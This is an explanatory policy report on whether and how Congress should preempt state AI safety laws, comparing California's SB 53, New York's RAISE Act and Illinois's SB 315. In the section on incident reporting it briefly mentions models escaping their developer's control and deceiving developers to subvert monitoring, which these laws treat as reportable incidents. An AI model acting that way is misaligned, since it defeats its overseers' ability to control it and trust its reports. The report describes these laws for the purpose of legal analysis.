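# Federal preemption of state AI safety laws and how to stage the transition

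## What preemption is and which state AI safety laws it would displace

Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. In the United States, Congress and the state legislatures often regulate the same businesses, and preemption determines which rules a company must follow when federal and state rules overlap. Preemption is common. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer by lawyers who advise Congress, lists drugs and medical devices, banking, air transport, securities, car safety and tobacco among the industries that preemptive federal statutes shape.

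Between September 2025 and July 2026, the governors of California, New York and Illinois signed laws to address the risk that very capable AI models contribute to a catastrophe. The laws require companies that train such models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to state officials. Congress has not passed a similar law. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, according to Capitol News Illinois. If Congress does pass a law, it will have to decide what happens to the state laws, and it can choose among several legal instruments for doing so.

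### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds the judges of every state to it. The clause does not specify which state laws a given federal statute displaces, so courts ask what Congress intended. They look first at the statute's words, then at its structure and purpose, and they distinguish express, field and conflict preemption.

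Express preemption, the plainest kind, occurs when Congress writes into a statute that states may not have certain laws. For example, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred states from regulating the rates, routes or services of air carriers. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a Q&A by two supporters of preemption, cites it as a precedent for AI.

Field preemption does not require such a clause. Courts infer it where federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves states no room to add to it, or where the federal interest in the subject dominates. In a standard example, a state may not impose its own radiation-safety rules on a nuclear reactor, even if they are stricter than the federal ones and the operator could easily meet both.

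Conflict preemption arises when a particular state rule conflicts with a particular federal one. In some cases, a company cannot obey both. The Supreme Court interprets this impossibility broadly, so compliance can count as impossible even if the company could have asked federal officials for permission to follow the state rule or taken the product off the market. In other cases, a company could obey both, but the state rule obstructs what Congress or a federal agency set out to achieve. In the usual example, *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver hurt in a crash sued Honda under state law because her car had no airbag. Federal rules had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and the Court held that a state-law duty to install airbags would take away that choice.

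In *Geier*, the federal car-safety statute's express preemption clause did not cover the lawsuit, but federal law displaced the lawsuit anyway. So the Congressional Research Service tells legislators that courts may find implied preemption of state laws that an express clause does not cover. A federal AI statute could therefore list exactly which state laws it preempts and still displace others that conflict with it.

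Drafters also cannot count on courts to resolve doubts about preemption in one direction. The Supreme Court has at times applied a "presumption against preemption", under which federal law does not displace the states' historic police powers (their general power to protect health, safety and welfare) unless Congress made that purpose clear. It has also repeatedly ignored the presumption, and in 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute expressly preempts state law. Several federal appeals courts have followed that suggestion, but one still applies the presumption in areas that states have traditionally regulated. States have traditionally regulated safety, but AI development is too new to have much of a regulatory tradition at the state or federal level, so both sides could argue about whether the presumption applies.

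### Terms that recur in preemption bills

Suppose Congress requires AI companies to report a dangerous incident within 15 days, and a state requires a report within 72 hours. If the federal rule is a floor, it sets a minimum, and the state's 72-hour deadline still applies. If it is a ceiling, states cannot demand more, and a company that reports on the fifteenth day has complied. In a state with no reporting rule, the federal deadline applies either way.

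A savings clause protects specified categories of state law from preemption. The Congressional Research Service sorts these clauses into three types. Anti-preemption provisions state that the federal act does not displace certain state laws. Under compliance savings clauses, meeting the federal standard does not excuse a company from its other legal duties. Remedies savings clauses preserve existing rights to sue. How much a clause protects depends heavily on its exact wording (Duke University, 2022). The car-safety statute in *Geier* had a savings clause for common-law liability, but the Supreme Court still held that the suit against Honda was preempted.

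A generally applicable law is one that does not single out AI, such as a law on fraud, negligence or deceptive advertising. Preemption proposals usually spare such laws, but they can displace one part of a statute and leave the rest in force. Frazier and Thierer give the example of a state privacy law that applies to businesses whatever technology they use. If the legislature amends it to require impact assessments only from companies that use AI models, an AI-specific preemption clause would leave the general law in place but may displace the amendment.

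A moratorium bans state regulation for a fixed period, whether or not federal rules replace it. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025, but the Senate removed it from the bill. A sunset is a date on which a law expires unless the legislature renews it. Congress can attach a sunset to the preemption clause, to the federal safety rules or to both. If the clause expires first, states regain their power while the federal rules continue. If the rules expire first, companies have no AI-specific safety duties under federal or state law until the clause expires too.

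### The three catastrophic-risk laws

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the first text put "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendments brought the act close to California's and moved its effective date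 from the ninetieth day after signing to January 1, 2027.

Illinois came third with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Capitol News Illinois, which covered the event. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives July 7. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its heaviest duties begin a year later.

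| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | Sept. 29, 2025 | Dec. 19, 2025; final version March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Effective date | Jan. 1, 2026 | Jan. 1, 2027 | Jan. 1, 2027; framework and audit from Jan. 1, 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
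| Public documents | Safety framework (large developers); transparency report for each new model (all) | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Outside audit | None | None | Annual, large developers only |
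| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The three legislatures used nearly identical definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York exempts in-state universities doing academic research.

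All three acts focus on "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

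None of these laws sets a standard for how safe a model must be. A large developer writes its own "frontier AI framework", publishes it and must then follow it. The enacted text of the California act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), lists ten topics that the framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the risks of the company's own internal use. The company chooses what to promise on each topic. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that omits a topic or breaks its own framework, but a lenient framework that covers every topic appears to comply with the act.

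Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the role outside evaluators played. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they explain the redaction. Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, by default every three months.

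The duty to report incidents is narrower than the term "critical safety incident" suggests. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. However, if a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring or controls, the developer must report it even if nobody was harmed, provided the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, which can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

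A House discussion draft of June 2026 adopted California's 15-day deadline, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes in comparing the draft with the state laws. If Congress enacted that deadline as a ceiling, it would preempt the two 72-hour rules.

Illinois alone requires AI developers to undergo an outside audit. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as such, whichever is later. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers whether the company has substantially complied with the act and how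 good its internal controls are, not whether the model is safe. Qualified auditors may be scarce at first. Latham & Watkins expects financial auditors to lack expertise in AI safety, and AI safety researchers to lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

Only the state attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and only against large developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law in all three states but faces no such fine. The fines for large developers are small. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the $3 million maximum for a repeat violation is 0.6 percent of a year's revenue. Beyond the duty to publish, the fines mainly add a formal finding that a company broke its own promises, which investors, customers and courts can read.

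New York and Illinois go further than California by barring large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, a requirement that a federal drafter could overlook. It resembles a license, but the statement covers ownership and contacts and includes no evidence of safety, and the fine for not having one is $1,000 a day. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write regulations and consider additional reporting duties. New York's requirements can therefore grow without another vote of the legislature, and a preemption clause that names only state "laws" would invite a dispute over whether it covers the department's rules.

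California and Illinois protect employees who report catastrophic risks or violations, and forbid contracts that would prevent such reports. The final New York act has no such protection. A broad enough federal preemption clause could remove these employment rules along with the publication duties, whether or not Congress intended it to.

All three laws let a federal standard replace some or all of their requirements. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that chooses to follow the designated standard counts as complying with the state's reporting section, and a breach of the federal standard becomes a breach of California law. New York has the same mechanism but asks for a copy of each federal report. In Illinois the federal standard can replace the whole act if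 it also requires equivalent independent audits. Davis Polk observed after the final New York signing that no federal reporting standard yet existed for the states to designate. Under these provisions, state officials judge whether a federal standard is equivalent and can withdraw the designation, whereas preemption takes that judgment away from them.

SB 53 also includes a provision that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, though the Supremacy Clause would produce that result anyway. The severability clauses in the three acts matter more in practice because they keep the rest of each law in force if a court strikes down one part. For example, a federal statute that displaced only incident reporting would leave the published frameworks and the Illinois audit in place.

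States have also preempted local AI rules. California's act displaces any city or county rule adopted since January 1, 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

### Other state AI laws

Catastrophic-risk laws are a small part of what states have done about AI. California alone enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, including SB 53 (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025). Unlike the RAISE Act, most state AI laws and bills deal with matters such as bias and discrimination (Fisher Phillips, *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*). Other subjects of state attention include companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decision-making (ZwillGen, 2025).

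These laws bind different parties than SB 53 and its two successors do. A discrimination law typically binds deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use an AI system to screen job applicants or price loans. Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, which has since been the subject of litigation, binds both deployers and the developers who supply them. A chatbot law binds the company that offers the chatbot to the public, which may not have trained a model itself. Laws on deepfakes (faked images, video or audio of real people) mostly bind whoever makes or spreads the fake. Illinois's Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act covers contracts for digital replicas of a person, and SB 315 uses that act's definition of AI.

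The laws also address different harms. An applicant rejected by a biased system or a teenager harmed by a chatbot is an identifiable victim who may be able to sue under ordinary law. The catastrophic-risk laws address events for which a lawsuit would come too late, which helps explain why they rely on advance disclosure and prompt reports. Preempting a chatbot law removes protection against harms that are already happening, while preempting SB 53 removes a source of warning, a loss that might go unnoticed for years.

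Some preemption proposals would displace all of these laws. The 2025 moratorium covered "automated decision systems", so it would have blocked most AI-specific discrimination laws. The much narrower June 2026 House draft would have barred only state laws that specifically regulate the development of an AI model, for three years, and would have left laws on distribution and use in place.

Even that narrower distinction is hard to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum expects a law on how companies offer chatbots to survive such a clause more easily than one that requires changes to how a model is trained or tested before release. The safety laws raise the same difficulty. SB 53, for example, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a model and to report a loss of control that happens after release. A company could argue that a ban on regulating "development" frees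 it from those duties, while the state could argue that it does not.

### The position in December 2026

No federal statute preempts state AI laws. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, calls for measures, including possible lawsuits, against state AI laws that the administration considers excessive, but it did not repeal any of the three safety laws.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Neither reaches the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a preemption law, or a federal safety law without preemption, still needs Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER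 Act to displace only state laws less stringent than its own rules.

The new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois acts take effect. Any preemption law it passes will displace laws that companies already follow and state offices administer, except for the Illinois framework and audit duties, which start a year later.

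## Whether to preempt at all

Congress could leave the state laws alone. Supporters of preemption argue that complying with fifty sets of rules costs more than complying with one, that companies build AI models for a national market, that early state rules may become hard to change before anyone knows whether they work, and that federal officials have more technical expertise than state officials. Opponents doubt that Congress would replace the state laws it removed. These arguments lead to different conclusions for the three catastrophic-risk laws than for state AI laws as a whole, but people on both sides often use evidence about one group to argue about the other.

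### The cost of many rulebooks

Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. On a Washington panel on December 1, 2026, he asked for a national standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports his warning that differing rules burden smaller businesses most, and that some may stop serving states where compliance is too hard.

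Supporters usually begin with the number of state AI bills. *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, reports that states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, based on a National Conference of State Legislatures list last updated on July 10 of that year. Other trackers report similar or higher totals. MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, counted 1,208 bills and 144 new laws for the full year in *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159 laws, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026).

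The count is about right, but most of these laws impose no requirements on AI companies. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) sorts the 136 laws enacted by late November by whom they bind, and finds that 110 of them, or 81 percent, put no mandate on private developers or deployers. Almost half of the 136 dealt with deepfakes, and 19 bound only public bodies. Of the 26 laws with private mandates, 21 were confined to particular uses or professions, such as therapy chatbots or insurers' reviews of medical claims, and the other five, including SB 53, were broad.

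The number of bills also shrinks when the count is limited to the private sector. The National Conference of State Legislatures itself tracked 589 private-sector AI bills in 2025, about half the headline number, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) counted only 210 that could affect private companies directly or indirectly. But neither a high count nor a low one shows how much state laws cost companies, since one broad law can cost a company more than a hundred narrow ones.

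Wagener estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. The smaller of the two sources of savings, cheaper contracts, accounts for $39 billion. The government would spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. CCIA's own research found that workers who use AI tools are 15 percent more productive, and Wagener assumes that uniform rules would raise AI adoption among contractors by 20 percent. Multiplying the two gives a 3 percent productivity gain, which he expects competition to turn into lower bids.

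The other $561 billion is tax revenue. Wagener starts from a projection that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, spreads the gain evenly over ten years, and assumes that the Treasury collects 17.3 percent of it, the historical average. The projection comes from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Its paper, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025), compares an economy that uses generative AI with one that does not. It does not model state regulation.

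Wagener attributes all of Arnon's gain to preemption, which assumes that AI would add nothing to GDP through 2035 if state AI laws stayed in force. Yet he claims only that, without preemption, most of the benefits would come after the ten-year window. If preemption accounted for a fifth of the gain, the proportion he uses for contractors, the tax figure would fall to about $112 billion, though that fifth is also an assumption. Arnon's "very preliminary" estimate is that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same decade, which is less than Wagener attributes to preemption alone.

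Six months earlier Wagener had published a lower figure in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). The two versions use much the same reasoning with different inputs:

| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from AI tools | 25% | 15% |
| Extra adoption due to preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Savings on federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
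| Added GDP over ten years | $1.2 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| Added tax revenue | Up to $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | Up to $269 billion | $600 billion |

The total more than doubled because Wagener replaced Goldman Sachs's growth projection with Arnon's. Neither version measures what any state law costs. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the $600 billion rests on CCIA's own assumptions, not an independent estimate.

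The Congressional Budget Office scored parts of the Senate's 2025 moratorium section and found a small budgetary effect, according to Axios (2025). That section worked through federal broadband grants, so the score is a weak test of Wagener's theory.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, extended a projection for Colorado to the whole country. A study by the Common Sense Institute had projected that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs by 2030 because of its 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination. For the Chamber, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) used a macroeconomic model from the firm REMI to estimate the effects if the act's projected 1 percent loss of productivity occurred nationwide. They estimated that the economy could lose up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030.

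This estimate assumes that all fifty states adopt the same strict law. It therefore measures the cost of strictness, and a federal statute with Colorado's content would cost just as much. The estimate is also out of date, because Colorado's legislators cut the act back in 2026 and, as Brennen reports, broad laws on algorithmic discrimination have almost disappeared from state agendas.

Independent measures of compliance cost are scarce and unreliable. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S*, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, examined official estimates for several rules, including California's new privacy regulations, which cover automated decisions. He calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable". As a check, he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours required, and all three gave much higher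 costs than the official sources. Rinehart (2025), in *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, used four language models the same way and estimated that a bill on automated decisions would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over a decade. The exercise relies on language models' guesses about staffing rather than data on company spending, so it shows mainly that the official figures may be too low.

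*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could take up to 17 percent of the total cost of an AI system, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. The AI Act is a single rulebook, so these costs come from its requirements, not from differences between countries' rules.

The patchwork argument is about the extra cost of rules that differ between states, and none of these studies measures it. Doing so would require comparing companies under one rule with companies under several equally strict ones. The burden could still be real. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, describes inconsistency between states, rather than any single rule, as the main problem for its members. But most startups fall below the thresholds of the catastrophic-risk laws.

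### How far the frontier laws conflict

A large developer can obey the California, New York and Illinois acts at the same time. Meeting the shorter New York and Illinois deadline for incident reports also satisfies California's. One framework covering the shared list of topics can serve in all three states, and neither California nor New York law forbids the audit that Illinois requires. The remaining burdens are duplicate reports to different agencies, two registrations, fees in New York and Illinois, and the audit.

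Lawyers who advise these companies describe the extra work as small. Latham & Watkins expects that, until the audit duty begins, existing compliance programs will need "only modest adjustments" for Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have set a de facto national standard, since developers will operate in those states. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

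New York's and California's laws could easily have clashed. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also covered companies based on their spending on computing power instead of their revenue. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* traces how Governor Hochul's amendments removed each of these differences from California's SB 53. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls this a case of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other governments follow California's rules. New York voluntarily did much of what preemption would have done.

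The next state doesn't have to do the same. Each later act has also added requirements. New York added a shorter deadline and registration, and Illinois then added an audit. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill on safety protocols, incident reports and employee protection, and lawmakers there are considering mandatory audits. If several states required audits with different standards for auditors, a developer might have to pay for the same inspection several times.

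State demands do directly contradict each other in other fields. At the December panel, Schruers gave the example of online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while also restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He said the goal is a harmonized national approach, not preemption "for its own sake." By that test, the frontier laws are among the least in need of preemption today, although they draw the most attention in Congress.

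### A national market and federal expertise

The case for federal rules on model development can be made before any conflict appears. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, starts from an economic theory that assigns each issue to the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its own policy. States do well where markets differ from place to place, as with housing or insurance, while central rules do better where there are large economies of scale. Developing a model costs a great deal up front, serving one more customer costs little, and the same model goes to every state. A state that regulates development therefore affects companies and users everywhere, but its legislators answer only to its own voters.

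Some opponents of broad preemption accept much of this. Charlie Bullock writes that in an ideal world the federal government would be the main regulator of frontier AI development. Fiefia wants states to keep authority over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety, but would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

A single state can also impose its preferences on the country. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. It took effect in 2016, and within a month President Obama signed a much weaker federal standard that barred state labels. Fu and Phillips-Robins draw three conditions from that episode and others: the state's rule must be an outlier, it must be a bad rule, and it must be likely to become the national standard in practice. Vermont's law met these conditions, since scientists broadly agreed that modified foods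 posed no added risk and about half the states had similar bills or ballot measures pending.

Fu and Phillips-Robins wrote in September 2025, before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, and found no outlier on AI that met all three conditions. The frontier laws now meet the third because they work as a national standard, but they hardly meet the other two, since three states share the template and its content closely follows what leading developers had already promised. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with international and industry frameworks, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The Illinois audit requirement comes closest to being an outlier, but no company has yet had to undergo an audit, so it is not known whether the rule is a bad one.

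A subtler worry is that poor early rules get locked in, because companies build compliance systems around them and agencies hire staff to enforce them, which makes them expensive to undo. Bullock accepts this as a fair argument for preempting early. But states have so far revised their laws quickly. Colorado postponed its discrimination act before it took effect and then narrowed it, and New York rewrote the RAISE Act within about three months of signing it. A bad federal rule could last longer, since only Congress can amend a federal statute, and if the statute is a ceiling, no state can demonstrate a better alternative.

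Federal agencies do have advantages in technical work. Fu and Phillips-Robins point to the thousands of scientists at the Food and Drug Administration and the two resident inspectors the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at every commercial nuclear plant. Few states could match either. The nearest federal equivalent for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for national security risks. The federal government also has expertise in biological and chemical weapons, and it can recruit AI specialists more easily than a state can.

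How much federal expertise matters depends on what a law asks officials to do. The three state acts mostly require them to receive documents and take companies to court over broken promises. A law that made officials judge whether a model was safe would need far more expertise, and the federal case is strong for a law like that. But CAISI can test models whether or not Congress displaces a state disclosure law, so federal capacity is a better argument for federal action than for removing state rules. That capacity is also incomplete. Fu and Phillips-Robins judged in 2025 that the United States had a long way to go to match Britain's AI Security Institute. At the December panel, Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, questioned whether existing federal agencies have the expertise and coordination the job requires.

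Companies that expect lighter rules from Washington may not get them. A single regulator can become a bottleneck, and critics have long accused federal nuclear and drug regulators of slowing innovation more than safety requires. Brennen notes that the Trump administration opposes state frontier laws but has itself restricted or delayed the release of advanced models on national security grounds.

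Supporters also appeal to security and competition with China. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), which a group of organizations sent to Congress in January, argues that fragmented regulation threatens national security and asks for temporary preemption while Congress develops a framework. Katie Fry Hester, a Maryland state senator, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argue in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* (2025) that China has far more national AI regulation than the United States and has kept catching up regardless. Their point weakens the claim that regulation would make the United States fall behind China, but it does not address fragmentation, because China's rules are national.

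### What could be lost

States can try a rule, see how it works and change it, while other states and Congress watch. Hung (2026), in the law review article *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, bases an argument for shared federal and state authority mainly on this point, and challenges the idea that uniform rules are inherently more stable. Some of this learning has already happened. Colorado tried a broad discrimination law, Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, Texas narrowed its own bill before passing it, and other states moved on to narrower subjects. Chatbot laws, by contrast, spread. California and New York passed the first laws on companion chatbots in 2025, and 14 more companion-chatbot or similar laws followed in the first half of 2026, eight of them in states under full Republican control. The new laws differ on age verification and parental oversight, so Congress will have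 several versions to compare.

So far legislators have learned mostly what can pass and what companies will tolerate. It is harder to tell whether the frontier laws reduce risk, and SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months. Preemption in 2027 could end the state laws before there is evidence of whether they work, and before anyone has carried out an audit under Illinois law.

Congress might also remove the state rules without replacing them. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a white paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, grants that uniform rules could spare small companies high compliance costs and help American firms compete abroad. But Haykel's review of enacted state laws finds that the 2025 moratorium would probably have voided, among others, an Illinois law against discriminatory use of AI in hiring and a Utah law requiring disclosure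 when consumers deal with generative AI. The moratorium offered no federal substitute for either. Hester and Marcus argue that the realistic alternative to a state patchwork is almost no lasting federal AI law.

Opponents of preemption see data privacy as a worrying precedent. States passed privacy laws because no federal standard existed, and PYMNTS (2025) reports the same explanation for the surge of AI bills. Bullock argues that preemption is the main thing opponents can trade for federal safety rules, because industry wants it. If Congress grants preemption first and promises rules later, companies have less reason to support the rules. None of the three panelists in December expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year.

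The last objection to preemption is that AI changes too quickly. Fiefia said of a proposed federal bar on state rules that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Bullock, writing in November 2025, notes that three years earlier the public had not yet seen ChatGPT. If Congress had barred state action in 2022, it would have been guessing about chatbots, and states could not have responded to the harms that followed. But state laws also become outdated. The computing threshold that the three frontier acts share may soon cover the wrong models. SB 53 has the California Department of Technology recommend updated definitions, and New York lets an agency write new rules. Federal law could use the same methods, so the danger is a preemption clause that outlasts the rules meant to accompany it.

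### Dividing authority step by step

*AI Federalism* (Bullock 2025) makes a historical case for the objection about speed. It argues that legislators cannot know in advance which problems a new technology will create, so they cannot sensibly divide authority over it at the start. In every case the paper examines, including railroads, telecommunications, nuclear power and the internet, Congress, courts, agencies and states settled the division over decades, in response to events. Congress preempted particular kinds of state law during that time, usually after deciding how the federal government would treat the subject.

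Electricity is an extended example of this process. Cities regulated it first, and states began to take over in 1907. In 1935, after courts had struck down state regulation of interstate sales, Congress gave a federal commission authority over interstate transmission and wholesale prices and left retail sales to the states. States and cities still license electricians and decide how deep to bury power lines. Bullock writes that if Congress had barred state regulation of electricity in its first decade, the federal government would have had to do that work itself.

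Airline regulation followed the same course. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act twenty years after putting the airspace under a federal agency, and the Act left state laws on lost luggage and airport zoning in place. Soon after the Wright brothers' first flight, nobody could have settled who should control airport noise, because modern airports did not exist.

Fu and Phillips-Robins reach a similar conclusion from other cases, placing the best moment for preemption after state laws have begun to conflict and before they become entrenched. California set the country's first limits on car emissions in the 1960s, but carmakers asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began to consider their own. Congress authorized federal emission rules in 1965 and overrode state rules two years later, with an exception for California. Food manufacturers sought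 preemption of state labeling rules in the late 1980s, once many states were drafting bills, and Congress agreed after writing strict rules that states could enforce but not change.

Some preemption laws have removed state power without adding federal regulation. The 1978 Airline Deregulation Act reduced federal control at the same time, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act limited state taxes on internet access. Bullock accepts both as legitimate because Congress chose a narrow, well-understood subject and decided that no government should regulate it. Most supporters of the 2025 moratorium had not decided that AI should go unregulated. They proposed to preempt state laws first and regulate later, an approach for which Bullock finds almost no precedent. Past practice cannot prove that this approach would fail, and Fu and Phillips-Robins caution that Congress has not always divided authority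 well.

The best reply is that piecemeal preemption only works if Congress can return to a subject repeatedly. In the 1960s, Congress could authorize emission rules and revisit preemption two years later. A polarized Congress may pass only one major AI law in a decade, or none, and state laws will accumulate in the meantime. Bullock concedes that piecemeal preemption may be harder now than in the twentieth century, and he thought the most likely outcome of the 2025 negotiations was no deal. On this view, legislators should settle as much as they can when they get a rare chance to pass a law.

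Congress still passes narrow technology laws when both parties want them. One example, which the Chamber of Commerce cites with approval, is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, on intimate images published without consent. A law like this is easier to pass than one that divides power over a whole industry, so it is only partial evidence that Congress can still legislate step by step.

The reply is also an argument against broad preemption. If Congress seldom legislates, it will seldom fix a clause that preempts too much, and states could not fill the gap in the meantime. A bad state law is easier to fix because the state can amend it, as Colorado did, and Congress can still override it later. The exception is a harsh state rule on model development that binds the whole country while only one legislature can change it. A Congress that expects a single chance has good reason to write a full federal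 rule for frontier developers and preempt the matching state duties. It has much less reason to preempt chatbot or hiring laws that it has no plan to replace.

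## Who can preempt: Congress, agencies, the courts or the President

Since December 2025 the Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress, through an executive order, two agency proceedings, a lawsuit and direct pressure on state legislators. If any of these worked, supporters of preemption could get what they want without bargaining over federal safety rules. So far none has struck down a state AI law, though the lawsuit has delayed enforcement of one.

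### What the executive order can do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. It commits the government to a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI and directs federal officials to act against state laws inconsistent with it.

The order does not itself void any state law. The Supremacy Clause ranks the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law, but it does not list executive orders. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, and it has the force of law only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president the relevant power. No statute lets a president set aside state AI laws. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) criticized major news outlets for reporting that Trump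 had blocked states from passing such laws.

What a president can do is tell federal lawyers whom to sue, grant officials whom to fund and regulators what to consider. The order does all of this, and most of the work is late or unfinished:

| Task | Due | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | Jan. 10, 2026 | Memo of Jan. 9 set it up |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | Not out by April 24 |
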